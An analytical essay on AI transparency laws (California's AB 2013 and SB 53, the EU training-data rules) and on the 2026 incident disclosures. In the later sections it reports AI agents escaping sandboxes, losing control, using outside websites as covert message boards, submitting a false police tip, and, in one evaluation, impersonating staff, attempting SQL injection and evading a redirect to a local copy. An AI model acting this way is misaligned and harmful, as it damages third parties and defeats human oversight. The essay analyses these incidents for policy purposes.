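California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents in response. OpenAI's is short and lists broad types of sources, such as public data, partner data and synthetic data. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, and acknowledged that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item the statute lists, which raises doubts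 about whether the other two documents comply.

A fourth developer, xAI, instead sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. xAI argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and forces it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution.

Less is known about compliance with the EU's rule on training-data summaries. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025, and the duty to publish began on 2 August 2025. But the Commission could not fine developers for breaking the rule until August 2026, so the first year shows little about how they behave when they can be fined.

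California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incident reports. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported early on that the state had not released its official reporting system and was offering only contact details. In February, Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to judge whether it worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

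By November, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment were still treating the law as an experiment in its early stages. Their report, a guide for the officials who have to implement it, leaves open which companies such laws should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should decide which incident reports need attention first. They call SB 53 a critical first step but say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors know the subject well but have since moved to organisations with an interest in how these questions are settled, which is relevant when weighing their views. They include one who moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

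The first official figures will come in 2027, when the state starts publishing a report on critical safety incidents. Khari Johnson (2025) wrote for CalMatters that the report will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved. Researchers will also struggle to tell whether a particular developer is reporting everything it should.

### The missing risk tiers

One dispute shows how SB 53 can work without much help from the state. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign each risk a tier from one to three, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

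The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then looked for the tiers and found none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. The group says this broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

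OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under an older system, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. The company says the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk the summer's incidents had made most urgent.

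OpenAI may have assigned a tier without publishing it. A dated internal assessment would show whether OpenAI had considered loss of control before each release, and Attorney General Rob Bonta could ask for it. The Midas Project can't sue for it, because SB 53 gives private parties no right to enforce its disclosure rules, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

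Critics had expected enforcement to depend on outsiders in this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state relying on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. Both analyses assessed the law's text before there was much practice to examine, but the dispute over the tiers supports them, because the law gave the Midas Project a specific promise to check but no way to find out whether OpenAI had kept it.

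California has since begun to regulate the people who might do such checks. Two laws signed in September 2026 will require anyone who audits AI companies' compliance with state law to register and to keep audit reports for at least ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives 2029 as the start date for registration, though the governor has ordered officials to speed up parts of the plan. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

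### The state's case against OpenAI

California's largest enforcement action so far seems to rest mostly on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but does not mention a claim under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the argument, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice.

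The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. The state also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from unlawful conduct, which could matter much more to the company than the penalties.

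OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had subpoenaed the company in October, so the number may well have come from his investigation. If so, he used his power to demand answers to get information that the law's routine filings had not made public.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's claim that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. OpenAI did publish more about the breach than California required, but that doesn't answer the charge that its earlier safety promises misled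 people. No court has ruled on that charge.

### How transparent are developers?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their main models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the developer has disclosed a particular piece of information. Ten indicators in the first edition concerned data, including its size, how the developer processed it, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material.

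The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The editions are not fully comparable. For the first, the researchers searched for public information themselves, but for the second they asked developers to submit reports, which included information that had not been public. The third used revised indicators, including new ones on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and covered some companies for the first time.

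A change in indicators can lower a developer's score even if it discloses as much as before. Suppose Alder's developer satisfied 12 of the 20 indicators that the researchers removed, but only two of the 20 that replaced them. Its score would fall by ten points although it had withdrawn nothing. To measure the trend, researchers would have to score the same companies on only the indicators that did not change.

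The index also can't show much about the effect of the laws, because its first two editions came out before the main EU and California duties began, and the third came out four months after the EU's began and just before California's. The three editions are more useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

Shen and colleagues also object that the index doesn't make clear what each disclosure is supposed to achieve. A developer could gain a point for disclosing information that helps nobody, but get no credit for a record that an investigator might need.

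### Three gaps in the rules on training data

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that explain why a law can produce disclosures and still disappoint the people it was meant to help. The gaps concern what the law requires, whether anyone enforces it, and whether the information leads to change.

The first is the specification gap. A novelist might want to know whether Alder's developer trained the model on her book. A summary under AB 2013 might tell her that the data included copyrighted books. To find out about her own, she would need a way to submit the text and get a yes or no, which no current policy requires. The answer could still mislead her if the developer searched only for exact phrases, because that search would miss a translation or a close paraphrase. She can't find out by testing Alder herself, because a model can learn from a book without repeating it, and can sometimes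 produce a passage word for word without having been trained on that exact text.

Data summaries can also leave out the decisions that matter most. A developer can make a model fairer by giving some examples more weight during training, so a balanced dataset is neither necessary nor enough to produce an unbiased model.

Some of AB 2013's vagueness came from a compromise. Early on, industry groups objected that the bill was technically unworkable and threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. OpenAI and Google took advantage of this wording, which the industry had helped to obtain, when they posted broad statements.

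The enforcement gap is partly about money, because a developer that considers only its legal costs has good reason to disclose as little as possible. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The attorney general can probably seek $2,500 penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, but a private person would have to show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and even then could win only a court order or their money back. A candid summary, meanwhile, might give a copyright owner the evidence for a far larger claim.

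Disclosures can be inaccurate when regulators lack the resources to check them, as happened with food labels in the United States. Officials tested random samples of food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies responsible later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Those agencies employed many scientists, whereas the ones that might check AI training data have few AI experts.

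The third gap is that accurate information may not improve conduct. Customers may have no better alternative, and companies may not respond as lawmakers wanted. When US law made companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. People with the allergy therefore learned less from the label. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company but gives copyright owners almost nothing to act on.

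Shen and colleagues draw direct evidence for the first two gaps from the text of AB 2013 and developers' responses to it. Their case for the third relies more on evidence from food, mortgage and privacy disclosures, so it is better read as a prediction about AI. They recommend a standard format, one responsible agency with enough staff, and disclosures designed for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else.

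### Which changes can be traced to a law?

Some documents are fairly easy to connect to a legal duty because they mention it. OpenAI's training-data page refers to the section of the California code that requires it, and Anthropic's summary has AB 2013 in its name. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. No comparison group is needed to conclude that the law at least influenced these documents.

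Changes in how developers train and test models are harder to trace. Good evidence would be a dated note saying that a team dropped a dataset to avoid disclosing it, or postponed a release because a required risk assessment wasn't finished. No such example has become public. OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project suggests that the rules didn't change how it assesses models. The company kept using its existing system and described the new framework as a way of relating that system to the rules.

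The law may still have influenced decisions that nobody outside the companies knows about. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about their risks or compliance, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, and that could make executives more careful. If developers had to keep research logs, the logs might show whether the law had these effects, which would give researchers better evidence about disclosure laws as well as about incidents.

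### What companies disclosed without a clear duty

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many more incidents in the autumn of 2026. After OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity, it notified dozens of outside organisations and published anonymised summaries of what its models had done. In *What Also Happened*, the newsletter writer Zvi quotes the company's statement that it was notifying third parties "on a rolling basis". OpenAI began by notifying those affected by cases where a model may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service, or where its misbehaviour had harmed someone else's website.

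The organisations that received a notice could use it to check their own systems, but the summaries were less useful to everyone else because they left out who was affected. Zvi complains that OpenAI released the news on Friday afternoons and let the affected organisations decide whether to go public. Letting a victim decide is reasonable when publicity might expose a security flaw, but it prevents outsiders from checking many of the summaries.

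Some disclosures came after outsiders had found evidence. In September, independent researchers reported that agents linked to OpenAI had used at least ten outside websites as message boards between May and July, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had not disclosed this activity. While reporters and researchers were uncovering incidents, the company said it would soon introduce a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by agents.

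Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police site. The model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, 83 days before the disclosure. The site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Lawmakers hope disclosure will encourage this kind of response, but Anthropic knew about the problem before it told the public, so the disclosure may have had nothing to do with the change.

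Government testers have published incidents too. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests agents' hacking abilities, it gives them access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters. The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one such test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Two reports about one failed test

On 13 November, two small organisations published reports on the same incidents. Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, had given agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data.

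Neely (2026) reports in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the agents searched for hidden parts of the site and tried an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and returned to it twice. Trajectory also admitted in its report that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave.

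These reports gave readers more useful information than the four items on California's incident form would have. Another evaluation company could check whether its own tasks were impossible, whether its instructions told agents never to stop, and who would take over if a manager was away. Epoch also proposed three minimum standards: getting a site's informed consent before a test, monitoring the agents during it, and reporting fully afterwards.

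Neely says no regulator required either report. He thinks each organisation had a strong reason to be honest because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, though he accepts that both organisations also had reputations to protect. He claims that the episode did more for evaluation standards in two weeks than any AI bill before a parliament, but there is no evidence for this, since nobody has shown that other evaluators adopted the standards.

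We also can't tell from the reports how often organisations stay silent after a similar failure. An evaluator that hid its mistakes wouldn't appear in a collection of voluntary reports, so even many good reports wouldn't show that a mandate was unnecessary.

### Why the autumn disclosures don't prove that mandates work

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by autumn the companies it covered were disclosing far more incidents. The timing alone does not show that the law caused the increase. By then the companies' agents had also become more capable, Hugging Face had exposed a serious breach, reporters were looking for others, and California was investigating OpenAI, any of which could have led to more disclosures.

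The same problem affects the companies' changes in conduct. OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced model after another sandbox escape on 20 September, and eight days later announced a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. These changes are more substantial than a new web page, but they came soon after specific failures, which are a more likely cause than a law in force since January. The law could have contributed by making executives worry about enforcement, but we can't tell how much from the timing alone.

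To separate these causes, researchers need to compare developers or models that faced the same publicity but different legal duties. The staggered start dates make some of these comparisons possible.

| Date | What begins | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU training-data summaries for new models | Documentation of models released just before and just after that date |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 and AB 2013 | The same developers' public documents before and after |
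| August 2026 | EU power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Detail in summaries published before and after fines became possible |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Time from discovery to report, in companies the law covers and companies it doesn't |
| 2 August 2027 | EU summaries for models already on the market before August 2025 | Whether developers document older models only as the deadline approaches |

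The last date offers perhaps the best test of whether disclosure duties change what developers do. Developers had to document models immediately if they released them after 2 August 2025, but they have two more years for older ones. If a company publishes summaries for its new models in 2025 and 2026 but waits until mid-2027 for its old ones, the legal deadline is the most likely reason. Public pressure would affect both groups, though probably not equally, because people pay less attention to old models. Some developers may also withdraw their old models before the deadline.

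New York's deadline could show whether a stricter rule speeds up reports. As in the mine study, researchers could compare the change in reporting times at the developers it covers with the change at smaller companies that report voluntarily. They would need the agencies to release the dates, and California's anonymised report may not link those dates to companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments disagree on key definitions and scope, so the same event could count as an incident in one place and not in another, which would further complicate the comparison. A federal law that replaced the state rules could end the comparison before it produced an answer.

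None of these comparisons measures safety. To measure it, researchers could use records that developers don't control, such as the server logs of websites that agents visit. The researchers who found the message boards relied on traces the agents had left on other people's sites. A group of websites could pool their logs, add some decoy pages and count attempted intrusions each month, before and after a new duty begins. The websites would have trouble identifying the source of some attempts. When Transluce found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government site, it couldn't confidently link those agents to OpenAI.

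They would also need to know how many times a developer ran its agents. Suppose the websites recorded 30 attempts by one developer's agents in a year when it ran them a million times with internet access, and 20 the next year, when it ran them 200,000 times. The count fell by a third, but the rate rose from three to ten per 100,000 runs. Only the developer knows the number of runs, so regulators could require it to disclose that number.
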